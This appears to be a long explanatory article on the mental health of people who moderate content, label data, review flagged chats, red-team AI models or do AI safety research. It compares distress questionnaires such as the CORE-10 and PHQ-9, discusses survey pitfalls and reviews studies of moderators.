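# Psychological wellbeing and burnout among people who do AI safety and red-teaming work

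## Who does this work and how it can harm them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and online platforms that use them, depend on people to find problems. Some watch videos and read messages that may be violent or abusive. Others test whether they can make an AI model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, produce something dangerous. A smaller number study whether future models could cause a catastrophe. All of this work is oversight, the human checking of AI systems, and it can wear people down or make them ill.

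Psychologists know most about people who review social media posts, less about red-teamers who attack AI models, and least about researchers who study catastrophic risk. Employers who want to protect a team therefore often have to apply findings about one occupation to another, which works only where the two jobs expose workers to similar things.

### An ordinary day in six jobs

Content moderators review posts that software or users have flagged and remove those that break the platform's rules. According to *Judgement call* (2025), a University of Queensland news release on research by Tania Chatterjee, moderators in India routinely receive about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 15 to 20 seconds for each. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) described the shift of Álvaro, a TikTok moderator in Bogotá, who worked from 6am to 3pm with two hours of breaks and a target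 of 900 videos. He once received a disciplinary notice for reviewing only 700.

In Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026), Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok for three years, says the videos include pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and animal abuse. TikTok took down more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them automatically, but the rest still numbered several million. A few moderators work directly for a platform, but most work for outsourcing firms outside the United States. For this reason, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues looked for participants in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines for *I've Seen Enough* (2025).

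Data labellers sort or rate text, images or model outputs to train models or filters. Much of this work is dull and harmless. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* gives examples of labellers marking chatbot answers as "helpful", "rambling" or "robotic". But someone also has to label violent videos to train a filter that blocks them. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate* retells the story of one such worker, Murmu, who viewed about 800 items a day from her home. It is almost impossible to tell from the job title alone how much graphic content a labeller sees. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, put data labellers in their comparison group because those labellers did not expect to handle large amounts of it.

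Labellers usually work for contractors or for online platforms that hand out tasks piece by piece. Their backgrounds vary. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who now train commercial models include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees.

Reviewing flagged chatbot conversations is closer to casework than to content moderation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and a trained employee or contractor then reviews the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation that leads to a ban. If a threat to other people looks imminent and credible, the company notifies the police. OpenAI has described the reviewers who handle plans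 to harm others as a "small team". A former reviewer in Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* compared the job to reading people's diaries for a living. Unlike a moderator who sees a stranger's video for seconds, a chat reviewer may follow one person's state of mind across many pages and then has to decide what happens to that person.

Many more people read chatbot conversations to improve AI models than for safety review. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that workers read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) puts their number in the hundreds. Smith (2025) described similar contractors at Meta. These workers see a good deal of private and sometimes painful material, but their job is more like data labelling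 than safety review because they rate answers and do not decide whether to call the police.

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an attacker or malicious user and trying to make it produce harmful output. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) breaks the task into steps. The red-teamer takes on the persona of, say, a harasser or a sex trafficker, invents a plan such a person might use against the system, tries it, and judges how harmful the result is. Preparation can include reading what real extremists write. The red-teamer then documents the result and starts again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this cycle "interactional labor" because the tester helps create the disturbing material.

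Red-teamers may spend less of the week on such content than moderators do. In a survey in *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), red-teamers reported a median of 15 hours a week, in stretches of about an hour and a half, while most respondents overall reported 30 to 40 hours. Only nine of the 67 respondents did any red-teaming, so their median is a rough estimate. Large AI companies keep their own red teams and also hire security firms, data-work vendors and outside experts. Sometimes they rely on volunteers, as at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, where more than 2,000 people attacked language models.

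An evaluator tests a model's dangerous abilities or behaviour, often before release. The daily work resembles software work. The evaluator writes a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, runs the model on it many times, and reads long logs of what the model did. If the model failed, the evaluator must work out whether it lacked the ability or the test was badly built. The evaluator then writes a report, often to meet a release date that someone else has set. Evaluators work in AI companies, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and in non-profit groups such as METR.

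Safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They run experiments on models, read and write papers, and argue with colleagues about what the results mean. Most encounter evidence and arguments every day about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but rarely see violent images. Some have salaried posts in companies, universities or government, while others belong to small groups whose funding depends on winning the next grant.

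These jobs overlap. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 25 of the 67 respondents did at least two of moderation, labelling and red-teaming, and four of the nine red-teamers did all three. Because a job title may not show what material a person sees, a manager who wants to know should ask what that person worked on last week.

### Three routes to harm

The best-known cause of harm is repeated exposure to disturbing material. Gauthier and colleagues explain this harm through social fear learning, in which people learn fear by watching others suffer as well as by suffering themselves. Such learning is useful when it keeps someone away from a dangerous road junction, but in a moderator it can attach fear to ordinary things that resemble the footage, such as a playground or a certain kind of room, which then bring the images back. The work differs from other jobs that involve second-hand trauma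 in the volume of material. A moderator may see hundreds of items in a day, while a detective or an ambulance dispatcher may deal with several terrible cases in a week.

Fear about where AI is heading can harm safety researchers even if they never see disturbing material. The fear comes from a belief that their job reinforces, since each new model that shows a dangerous capability in testing is a further reason to worry. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in January 2025 with a public warning that AI labs were racing ahead without robust safety solutions. A statement like this is good evidence of a researcher's beliefs but poor evidence of his wellbeing. It is also hard to support someone with this fear. A therapist can help a patient see that a feared event is very unlikely, but a safety researcher may have sound reasons for the fear and may know far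 more about them than the therapist does.

People can also be harmed by acting against their conscience, as when a red-teamer who detests racism spends an afternoon writing persuasive racist prompts, or by failing to prevent something they could have stopped. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user described gun violence scenarios over several days, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. Management decided against it, according to The Decoder, and months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Fortune (2026), which also relies on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes the decision to the employees themselves. The difference could matter a great deal to them, because an employee whose warning was overruled has grounds to be angry at the company, while one who argued for silence can blame only themselves.

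One person can be harmed in more than one way. A safety researcher who stays with an employer they believe is moving recklessly faces both fear and a conflict of conscience.

The table shows how strong the evidence is for each route to harm in each role. "Fairly strong" means several surveys with standard questionnaires, plus some diagnostic interviews. "Thin" means small studies or individual testimony, and "almost none" means the hazard is mainly inferred from the nature of the job.

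| Role | Disturbing material | Fear about AI | Acting against conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderator | Main hazard; fairly strong | Minor; almost none | Possible; thin |
| Data labeller | Depends on the task; thin | Minor; almost none | Possible; almost none |
| Reviewer of flagged chats | Main hazard; thin | Minor; almost none | Main hazard; thin |
| Red-teamer | Main hazard; thin | Possible; almost none | Main hazard; thin |
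| Evaluator | Depends on the test; almost none | Main hazard; almost none | Possible; almost none |
| Safety researcher | Rare; almost none | Main hazard; thin | Possible; thin |

### Deadlines, contracts and secrecy

Much of the harm to these workers comes from working conditions unrelated to AI or disturbing content. Moderators are under pressure to meet quotas, and evaluators and red-teamers to meet release dates. Labellers often have a fixed time for each task and no pay between tasks. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, two thirds reported waiting at their computers for at least three hours a week, and only 30 per cent received pay for time without tasks.

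Job insecurity adds to the strain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) attributes moderators' insecurity to outsourcing companies competing worldwide for the same contracts. Automation also threatens their jobs. In August 2025, for example, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Researchers on one-year grants are better paid but have similar difficulty planning their lives.

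Secrecy may be the most underrated of the three, because it makes it harder for people to get comfort from those close to them. Platforms often treat their moderation guidelines as trade secrets. Red-teamers may have to keep the flaws they find confidential, and non-disclosure agreements can stop workers from speaking about their conditions. Workers may be unable to tell a partner what upset them, and may not want to describe disturbing images even if they could.

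An employer who misidentifies the cause of a worker's distress will choose the wrong remedy, such as offering trauma counselling to someone with an impossible quota, or lowering the quota for someone who is troubled by the ethics of the work.

### Burnout, trauma and the other names for distress

People in these jobs often say "burnout" for any kind of misery at work. The World Health Organization uses the word more narrowly. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines it as a syndrome that results from chronic workplace stress "that has not been successfully managed", with three dimensions:

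- exhaustion or a loss of energy;
- mental distance from the job, or negative or cynical feelings about it;
- reduced effectiveness at work.

The World Health Organization defines burnout only in relation to work, and its International Classification of Diseases lists it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. The American Medical Association adds that it is important to rule out adjustment disorder, anxiety disorders and mood disorders. This matters because an employee with untreated depression who is told "you're burnt out, take a week off" may go months longer without treatment.

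Secondary traumatic stress describes trauma symptoms, such as intrusive images and avoidance, that come from exposure to other people's suffering. It is a useful description but, unlike post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), not a separate diagnosis. To be diagnosed with PTSD under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, a person must have been exposed to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. They must also have at least one intrusive symptom (unwanted memories, nightmares or flashbacks), one form of avoidance, two negative changes in thinking or mood, and two signs of heightened arousal, such as jumpiness or broken sleep. The symptoms must last more than a month and cause serious distress or impair the person's life.

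Second-hand exposure can qualify if it is repeated or extreme, but the manual also requires exposure to images on a screen to be part of the person's work. The same video can therefore meet the first criterion for the moderator who removes it but not for a user who scrolls past it. The wording fits red-teamers less well because it refers to details of traumatic events, and a scene invented by a model may show an event that never happened. It remains unclear how clinicians should treat that case.

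Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame or anger after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. Pendse and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist Brett Litz and his co-authors, who developed it in work on war veterans. Neither moral injury nor chronic strain is a diagnosis. Chronic strain is a plain name for persistent difficulty resting, switching off or staying motivated in someone who still functions and has no diagnosed disorder. It is easy to miss because the person still finishes their work on time.

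Suppose a moderator reviews a real video of a man beating a child. She removes it and asks to report it to the police, but her supervisor refuses because the shift is behind target. If she keeps seeing the child's face and starts to avoid the school near her home, she has secondary traumatic stress. If enough of these symptoms last more than a month and disrupt her life, a clinician may diagnose PTSD. She might instead have moral injury, where she sleeps without nightmares but can't forgive herself or her supervisor for failing to report the video. If after two years of such shifts she is exhausted, thinks the whole job is a sham and makes more mistakes than she used to, she has burnout. If she meets every target but can't stop thinking about the queue during her holiday, her condition is better described as chronic strain. She could have several of these at once, but only PTSD would be recorded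 as a disorder in her medical record.

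## How to measure distress in a team

No single questionnaire would cover everything that might be wrong with the moderator in that example. A trauma scale would detect her intrusive images but not her guilt, and a burnout inventory would detect her exhaustion but not the images. A manager therefore has to decide what to measure before choosing a questionnaire. In technology work, these questionnaires have been used mostly with content moderators.

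### What the questionnaires ask

The CORE-10 measures general psychological distress over the past week, and several studies of moderators have used it. Two of the ten questions in Connell and Barkham's *CORE-10 User Manual* (2007) are about anxiety and two are about depression. The others cover sleep, unwanted images or memories, having someone to turn to, finding it too much to talk to people, coping when things go wrong, and plans to end one's life. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, so the total ranges from 0 to 40. A score of 11 or more is in the clinical range, 15 marks moderate distress, 20 moderate to severe and 25 severe. Researchers also treat a score of 13 as a sign of possible depression. Adults in the general population average 4.7.

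The CORE-10 covers many problems but has only a question or two on each. A moderator who has unwanted images all the time and barely sleeps, but has no other problems, scores 4 on each of those two questions and 8 in total, which counts as low distress. The questionnaire is also weak on conscience and on fear about the future. Connell and Barkham shortened it from a 34-question version, dropping, among others, questions about self-blame, feeling shamed by other people and optimism about the future. They had sensible reasons (patients often skipped the question on self-blame, for example). But a team whose main hazard is moral injury or fear of a catastrophe will learn little from the remaining questions except that people are anxious or unhappy.

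The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) has one question for each of the nine diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode. Respondents rate how often each symptom bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). According to *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study of US sleep centres, mild symptoms start at a total score of 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20.

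The usual cut-off on the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 is 10. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, report that it flags 85 per cent of people with major depression and clears 85 per cent of those without it. Because most people do not have major depression, even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. In a team of 20 where two people are depressed, the cut-off would flag an average of 1.7 of those two and 2.7 of the other 18, or four to five people in total. Köse and colleagues warn that treating everyone flagged as depressed can overstate the true rate two- or threefold. A team also should not choose a cut-off that seems to suit its own staff. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, the best cut-off ranged from 3 to 18 across 100 studies, most of them small.

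A team probably doesn't need both the CORE-10 and the PHQ-9. Broglia and Vos (2026), in *Statistical relations among the CORE-10, PHQ-9 and GAD-7*, compared them in 1,103 people seeking therapy at an English community clinic. The scores overlapped heavily, and they suggest that one measure may be enough for a baseline. But the CORE-10 put 87.3 per cent of these people in the clinical range and the PHQ-9 only 71.0 per cent. A team that switched from the CORE-10 to the PHQ-9 between surveys could report a large improvement when nobody felt any better.

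Scales for secondary trauma directly cover the effects of disturbing material. The Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale has 17 questions on intrusion, avoidance and arousal over the past week. Gonzalez and Matias (2025) point out in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* that its designers intended it for clinicians with traumatised clients, so a threshold set for clinicians may not suit moderators. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, gave 160 moderators at one company a different 17-question scale, which also covers changes in belief, such as coming to think that most people are untrustworthy. They report average scores but no cut-off.

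Wellbeing scales measure good feelings instead of symptoms. The Short Warwick–Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale has seven statements about the past two weeks, including one about feeling optimistic about the future. Scores run from 7 to 35, where 19.5 or below is low and 27.5 or above is high. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 has five statements and is scored out of 100. A score of 50 or below is a reason to check for depression. These scales are quick and inoffensive, but they can miss the harm that matters most to a moderation team. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content every day had worse distress and trauma scores than other moderators, but their wellbeing scores did not differ significantly.

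The Maslach Burnout Inventory is the best-known burnout questionnaire. Its general version has 16 questions on exhaustion, cynicism and effectiveness at work, with answers from "never" to "every day". Researchers designed it to study workplaces, not to diagnose people, so it has no clinical cut-off, and any cut-off a manager invents will be arbitrary. Gonzalez and Matias cite a recent meta-analysis in which only a third of the studies that tested the inventory found sufficient consistency among its questions. The 19-question Copenhagen Burnout Inventory may suit AI work better, because two of its three parts apply to people without clients.

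| Questionnaire | Cut-off | Disturbing material | Fear about AI | Acting against conscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-10 | 11 out of 40 | One question on unwanted images | Only as general anxiety | Misses guilt and shame |
| PHQ-9 | 10 out of 27 | Only if it leads to depression | Only if it leads to depression | One question on feeling like a failure |
| Secondary trauma scale | None tested on this work | Detects it best | Misses it | Misses it |
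| Short Warwick–Edinburgh scale | 19.5 or below | Weak | One statement on optimism | Misses it |
| Maslach Burnout Inventory | No clinical cut-off | Misses trauma symptoms | Misses it | May show up as cynicism |

A team can fill the gaps by adding a couple of its own plain questions, such as how often in the past month work required people to do something they believed was wrong, or how often worry about AI stopped them resting. Because these questions haven't been validated, the answers are useful only for tracking the same people over time. The questions should go on a separate page because the CORE-10's licence lets people photocopy it for free but not change it.

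A high score on any of these questionnaires is a reason for a clinician to look further. In the US study by Gauthier and colleagues, five of 19 moderators scored above the cut-off on a PTSD questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one of them. The interviewers also found much more severe PTSD symptoms in moderators than in the comparison group of labellers and support staff, while the questionnaire showed no significant difference. This is possibly because the questionnaire covers trauma from any part of a person's life, and many people who label data have been through traumatic events outside work, such as car crashes.

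### Questionnaires made for other jobs

Gonzalez and Matias wanted to know which questionnaires would suit people who review harmful content. In May 2024 they searched Google Scholar for papers on measuring burnout, secondary trauma and similar conditions. They found 1,673 and kept the 143 that tested whether a questionnaire works in a particular occupation. These papers mention 184 measures of 85 things, from job pressure to personality. The review examines the 12 most relevant, which cover trauma, compassion fatigue, wellbeing, burnout and the satisfaction or strength that people can draw from helping others. Of the 143 papers, 76 tested the Maslach Burnout Inventory and only 12 tested the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale.

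They mainly object that these questionnaires suit therapists, nurses and social workers, who meet their clients and can try to help them. A question about feeling helpless to assist clients makes little sense to someone who removes a stranger's video and never learns what happened next. Some scales also assume that workers can choose their cases, or that they see a few terrible things rather than hundreds a day.

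Half of the eight questions on the Vicarious Trauma Scale concern the nature of the work, including how much distressing material the person sees. Someone who sees more of it will therefore tend to score higher even if it hasn't harmed them, so an employer can't use the scale to find out whether cutting exposure helps.

Language is another problem for a workforce spread over so many countries. Gonzalez and Matias found tests of the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale in only three languages, and tests of some other scales only in English. They strongly advise against comparing burnout scores between contractors in different countries, a comparison that a company with several contractors would like to make.

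The review included only papers in English, so it probably undercounts work in other languages. Its search terms also favoured conditions specific to caring work, and its 12 measures don't include the CORE-10 or the PHQ-9. Much of its criticism doesn't apply to those two, because their questions are about symptoms and never mention clients. Either is therefore a sensible starting point for any team, including red-teamers and safety researchers.

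### How a survey misleads

Even a good questionnaire can understate distress, because the people whom the work has harmed most may already have left. Suppose six members of a team of 20 score above a cut-off, three of those six resign, and three recruits who score below it replace them. The rate in the next survey will have halved, although nobody has recovered. This is a serious problem in content moderation because people do not stay long. In Spence and DeMarco's sample of 160, the average time in the role was under two years, and only seven people had done it for more than five.

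Those who stay may not answer honestly. Gonzalez and Matias note that people may avoid a diagnosis because of stigma and the consequences at work, which biases any study that depends on their answers. Nearly a third of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey were at least somewhat concerned about the confidentiality of their company's wellbeing service, and they reported more distress than the others. The most distressed people may therefore also be the most afraid to disclose it. Removing names from a survey gives little protection in a small team, where age, sex and job title are often enough to identify someone.

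People who answer a survey also differ from those who ignore it. Someone in distress may be keen to report it, or may be too exhausted to open the email. Spence and DeMarco had an unusually high response rate, with replies from 160 of about 200 moderators. Of the 160, 54 scored 13 or more on the CORE-10. The share among all the moderators could therefore be anywhere from about 27 per cent, if none of the 40 or so who didn't reply would have scored that high, to about 47 per cent, if all of them would have. Most surveys have far lower response rates, which makes this range much wider.

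A score means little without something to compare it with. In the US study by Gauthier and colleagues, 42.1 per cent of moderators scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, as did 30.8 per cent of the comparison group. The moderators' rate looks alarming next to the general population's, but with so few people the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. More moderators had also had major depression in the past (57.9 per cent, against 26.9 per cent of the comparison group). The researchers had not assessed anyone before the job began, so they could not tell whether moderation had caused those episodes or whether people with a history of depression were more likely to become moderators.

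### Six people out of twenty

Survey results from a small team are hard to generalise from, even when everyone answers honestly. If six people in a team of 20 score above a cut-off, exactly 30 per cent of the team scored high that week. But a manager usually wants to know something more general, such as whether the work tends to make people ill. Underlying rates from about 15 to 52 per cent (the 95 per cent interval) would fit the same count reasonably well.

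A change of two people next quarter is therefore weak evidence that distress in the team has changed. Four people above the cut-off would give 20 per cent, with an interval of about 8 to 42 per cent, and eight would give 40 per cent, with an interval of about 22 to 61 per cent. Both intervals overlap heavily with the first one. The fall to 20 per cent could happen because two people's CORE-10 scores dropped from 11 to 10, but a manager might credit it to a new wellbeing programme. In a department of 200 with the same 30 per cent rate, the interval would narrow to about 24 to 37 per cent.

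A small team can learn more by following each person's score over time. On the CORE-10, a change of six points or more is unlikely to be measurement error. If five people in a team of 20 have each worsened by that much since the last survey, something has probably happened, even if only two of them crossed the cut-off. A manager who already knows that the quota is impossible doesn't need a survey to justify lowering it. Gonzalez and Matias likewise argue that the field as a whole shouldn't delay improvements because measurement is difficult.

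### A procedure for monitoring a team

Measurement should begin after a person signs their employment contract and before they see any harmful material. The CORE-10 and a secondary trauma scale are enough at this stage. A burnout inventory can wait until the person has been in the job for a few months. The employer should never see an individual's baseline, or applicants will reasonably suspect it is used to screen them out.

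After that, everyone completes the CORE-10 every three months and the longer scales once a year. Each survey should also record how many hours the person spent on disturbing material in the past week and what kind it was. If possible, another team in the same company with similar pay, hours and deadlines should answer the same questions. Without that comparison, a stressful quarter for the whole company could look like an effect of red-teaming.

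An outside party, such as an occupational health provider, should hold the survey answers. The survey has to be confidential but not anonymous, because the provider needs to know who people are to follow their scores over time or help someone in danger. Gauthier and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which workers receive feedback on their own distress but the employer cannot see it. The contract with the provider should bar everyone at the employer, including managers and the human resources department, from seeing individual answers.

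The employer receives results only for groups of at least ten respondents. Ten is a judgement rather than a scientific threshold, but a much lower number makes it easy to guess who said what. The provider must also make sure that nobody can work out a smaller group's results by subtraction. If it reports averages for a whole team of 20 and for the 18 moderators in it, anyone can calculate the average of the other two. For a red team of six, the provider should pool the results with those of similar teams or report no figures.

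The provider should contact people about three months and a year after they leave, and count their answers with those of their former team. Gauthier and colleagues call for research that follows workers from onboarding to exit, but some symptoms of secondary trauma take time to appear, so it makes sense to keep following workers after they leave. To do this, the provider needs to get a personal email address and consent when it hires people, and assure them in writing that non-disclosure agreements don't cover answers about health.

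The provider also needs a rule for when to act on one person's answers, and staff must know it before they start the questionnaire. A clinician should call anyone who scores 25 or more on the CORE-10 within one working day. The same applies to anyone who gives an answer other than "not at all" to the question about plans to end one's life, whatever their total, because someone who scores the maximum of 4 on that question and reports no other problem has a total in the "healthy" range. Connell and Barkham advise following up a blank answer to this question too. The clinician should tell the employer nothing without the person's consent, and if a life is in immediate danger should call the emergency services, not the person's manager. A company that cannot arrange for a clinician to make these follow-up calls should not send out the questionnaire.

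## Moderators, labellers and chat reviewers who see harmful material every day

In two surveys by a research group at Middlesex University in London, between about a quarter and a third of content moderators reported moderate to severe distress, and those who saw upsetting material every day reported more distress than those who rarely did. Almost all the evidence on people who label toxic text or review chatbot conversations comes from journalists, so most claims about these workers' symptoms are inferred from findings about moderators.

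### Two surveys of moderators

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* reports an open survey of moderators, who were invited through social media and professional networks and asked to pass the invitation on. Of the 213 people who started the survey, 188 completed the CORE-10 and 167 reached the end. Respondents had been moderators for more than four years on average. The survey has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Moderators who felt that the job had damaged them may also have been more willing to answer.

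Spence and DeMarco then repeated the survey inside one company, which moderates content for the entertainment industry. Eighty per cent of those surveyed responded, so there is much less doubt about who answered. Nearly two thirds of these moderators were men, most lived in Asia and their average age was just under 30, whereas in the open survey women outnumbered men and the largest group lived in Europe.

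Participants in both surveys also completed the Short Warwick–Edinburgh wellbeing scale and a trauma scale that the Middlesex group had written for the first survey.

| Result | Open survey | Company survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the CORE-10 | 188 | 160 |
| Healthy range | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Clinical range | 53.0% | 43.1% |
| Score linked to depression (13 or more) | 47.6% | 33.8% |
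| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

The company survey is the better guide to how common distress is, though only for the workforce it covered. Its moderators averaged 10.7 on the CORE-10, just below the clinical range and more than twice the general population's average. Spence and DeMarco also compare them with students, 17.2 per cent of whom had moderate to severe distress in an earlier survey. The moderators were only modestly worse off.

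Moderators elsewhere may be worse off. Zevo Health, a company that sells wellbeing services, reports that 48.5 per cent of an international sample of moderators met the threshold for probable major depression and 25.9 per cent for probable PTSD. More than two thirds had moderate to severe physical symptoms. The sample presumably comes from Gauthier and colleagues, because Zevo Health's figures for American moderators match theirs. All these percentages come from questionnaires, so they probably overstate how many people an interviewer would diagnose.

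### Where the figure of 93.1 per cent comes from

Another, far more alarming claim is that 93.1 per cent of 188 moderators had moderate to severe distress. The 188 are the people who completed the CORE-10 in the open survey, and 6.9 per cent of them scored in the healthy range. Someone almost certainly counted the other 93.1 per cent as moderately to severely distressed, whatever their score.

The CORE-10's standard bands class a score of 0 to 5 as healthy, 6 to 10 as low distress, 11 to 14 as mild distress and 15 or more as moderate to severe. The 93.1 per cent therefore includes everyone who scored at least 6 out of 40. A person can reach 6 by having six of the ten problems "only occasionally" in the past week. About 13 of the 188 moderators were in the healthy range, about 65 had moderate to severe distress, and the remaining 110 or so, who make up most of the 93.1 per cent, had low or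 mild distress.

The correct figure for the open survey is 34.6 per cent. Spence and DeMarco summarise the two surveys as "25–33%", a loose rounding of 24.4 and 34.6. The same mistake with the company survey would give 75.6 per cent, because the share of its moderators in the healthy range also happened to be 24.4 per cent.

The mistake would mislead a manager who used 93.1 per cent as a benchmark. A team in which 40 per cent of people have moderate to severe distress is doing worse than the moderators in either survey, but it would look healthy against that figure.

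### Daily exposure

In the company survey, 46 of the 160 moderators saw content they found distressing every day, 43 weekly or monthly, and 71 less often or never. More than three quarters had encountered hate speech at work, and about a third child sexual abuse material.

Moderators with daily exposure scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those with weekly or monthly exposure, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw distressing content less often. Spence and DeMarco adjusted for age, sex, location and time in the role. The sample was small, so the estimates are rough, and the true gap between the daily group and the weekly or monthly group could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.4 points. Trauma scores followed the same pattern.

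In the published numbers, 30 of the 46 people with daily exposure (65 per cent) scored in the clinical range, compared with 39 of the other 114 (34 per cent). The other 16 with daily exposure scored 10 or less. Spence and DeMarco think some people are naturally more resilient to this work. That may be right, but some of the 16 may also have had milder material or only just started.

These results look more like a single step up at daily exposure than the dose-response effect Spence and DeMarco describe, in which more exposure goes with more harm. CORE-10 scores differ by only about 0.2 points between people exposed weekly or monthly and those exposed less often. If the step is real, giving people some days without disturbing material would help more than cutting weekly exposure to monthly. But the survey measured how often people saw distressing content, not how much, so one video a day and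 300 videos a day both count as daily exposure.

Neither survey found a significant link between exposure and wellbeing. In the open survey, wellbeing was higher among moderators who talked to colleagues about distressing material and lower among those who felt bad about taking breaks. The content may cause symptoms while the conditions of the job reduce people's enjoyment of life. The wellbeing scale may also be too general to detect the effects of one part of a job.

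Moderators who talked to colleagues or received feedback about how their work helps users were less distressed, and those who felt bad about taking breaks were more distressed. Once the researchers included all three factors in their model, exposure to harmful content was no longer significantly linked to distress or trauma. They conclude that good colleagues and feedback help protect moderators from the content.

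That conclusion goes further than the analysis. If support protects people, exposure should do less harm to those with support than to those without it, but the researchers did not report testing this. They put exposure and support into the same model, which shows that the two overlap but not that support reduces the harm from exposure. The moderators who see the worst material may be in the teams with the least support. Severe distress may also make people stop talking to colleagues. The researchers say that guilt about breaks may likewise be a symptom of distress.

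### How moderators cope

Spence and DeMarco also gave the company's moderators the Brief-COPE, a 28-question inventory of how people deal with stress. It measures three styles of coping:

- problem-focused coping, which means tackling the source of the stress, for example by planning what to do next;
- emotion-focused coping, which means trying to ease the feelings, often by turning to other people;
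- avoidant coping, which means not dealing with the problem, through denial or substance use, for example.

Moderators who relied more on problem-focused coping had less distress, fewer trauma symptoms and better wellbeing, while those who relied more on avoidant coping did worse on all three.

The paper contradicts itself about emotion-focused coping. One sentence in the results links it to less distress, but the next sentence and the discussion link it to more. The statistics reported with the first sentence give the strength of the link but not its direction, so they can't show which version is correct. The result gives managers no reason to discourage moderators from turning to each other for comfort, especially as respondents to the open survey who talked to colleagues were less distressed.

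Spence and DeMarco suggest training moderators in problem-focused coping. This could help, but moderators can only tackle the source of their stress if the job allows it, for example by letting them pause the queue or ask for a different one. Someone with 15 seconds for each item and a fixed quota can do very little about it. The link between coping and distress may therefore partly reflect how much control moderators have over their work.

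The finding on avoidance has some support from research that followed people over time. Zevo Health reports that avoidant coping predicted both PTSD and depression three months later. Avoidance is therefore less likely to be only a consequence of illness, although people in the early stages of depression may start avoiding things before their questionnaire scores reach the threshold.

### Intrusive images, avoidance and distrust

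A score of 20 on the CORE-10 gives little idea of what a moderator is going through. In *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 moderators from eight countries about their experiences. All worked full-time for commercial companies or for hotlines that deal with child sexual abuse material, and all had seen such material at work.

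The moderators described intrusive thoughts of the abuse, which came back in situations that resembled the footage. Some avoided children or became constantly watchful around them, and some felt that the job was incompatible with family life. They became more cynical about other people and came to see the world as darker. They also described anger, anxiety, tiredness and poor sleep.

A few moderators said at first that the job had not affected them, but all of them gave an example of a past or present difficulty when the interviewers asked further questions. Some effects may come on too slowly to notice, and some moderators may feel they have no right to complain about a job they agreed to do. So a manager learns very little when a moderator answers "yes" to "are you all right?"

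Many moderators learned to shut down their feelings during the first few months. One treated the material as if analysing a television series, and another said that colleagues "transform into robots". This is desensitisation, a weakening emotional response after repeated exposure. It helps people get through a shift, but some moderators could not stop thinking of the children in the material as real people, felt responsible for them, and looked at more of the material than the job required.

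Eleven volunteers cannot show how common any of this is. All of them worked with child abuse material, which may have effects, such as fear around children, that a moderator of terrorist videos would not experience.

In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024) describe a severe case from Barcelona, a 35-year-old woman who came to their psychiatric clinic in 2022. She had spent five years moderating content that included sexual assaults and child abuse, and had no relevant psychiatric history. For a year she had had daily panic attacks, along with insomnia, vivid nightmares and intrusive images of what she had seen. She was intensely afraid for her son's safety but avoided him. She distrusted the world around her, and her condition interfered with her ability to work.

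The psychiatrists diagnosed PTSD. With psychological treatment and sertraline, an antidepressant, she improved only partly and still had most of her symptoms. One patient can't show how often moderators become this ill or how well treatment usually works, since a psychiatric clinic sees only people who are already unwell. But the case shows that the harm can last after treatment begins, which is a good reason to act before someone has had daily panic attacks for a year.

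### What a single survey cannot show about cause

Both Middlesex surveys are cross-sectional. The researchers questioned each person once, so the results show that daily exposure and distress are associated, but not that the exposure came first. Someone who is already anxious may find more of the same queue distressing, and so report more exposure. To limit this problem, the researchers defined distressing content in the open survey as something the average person might find upsetting, but respondents still had to judge what that was.

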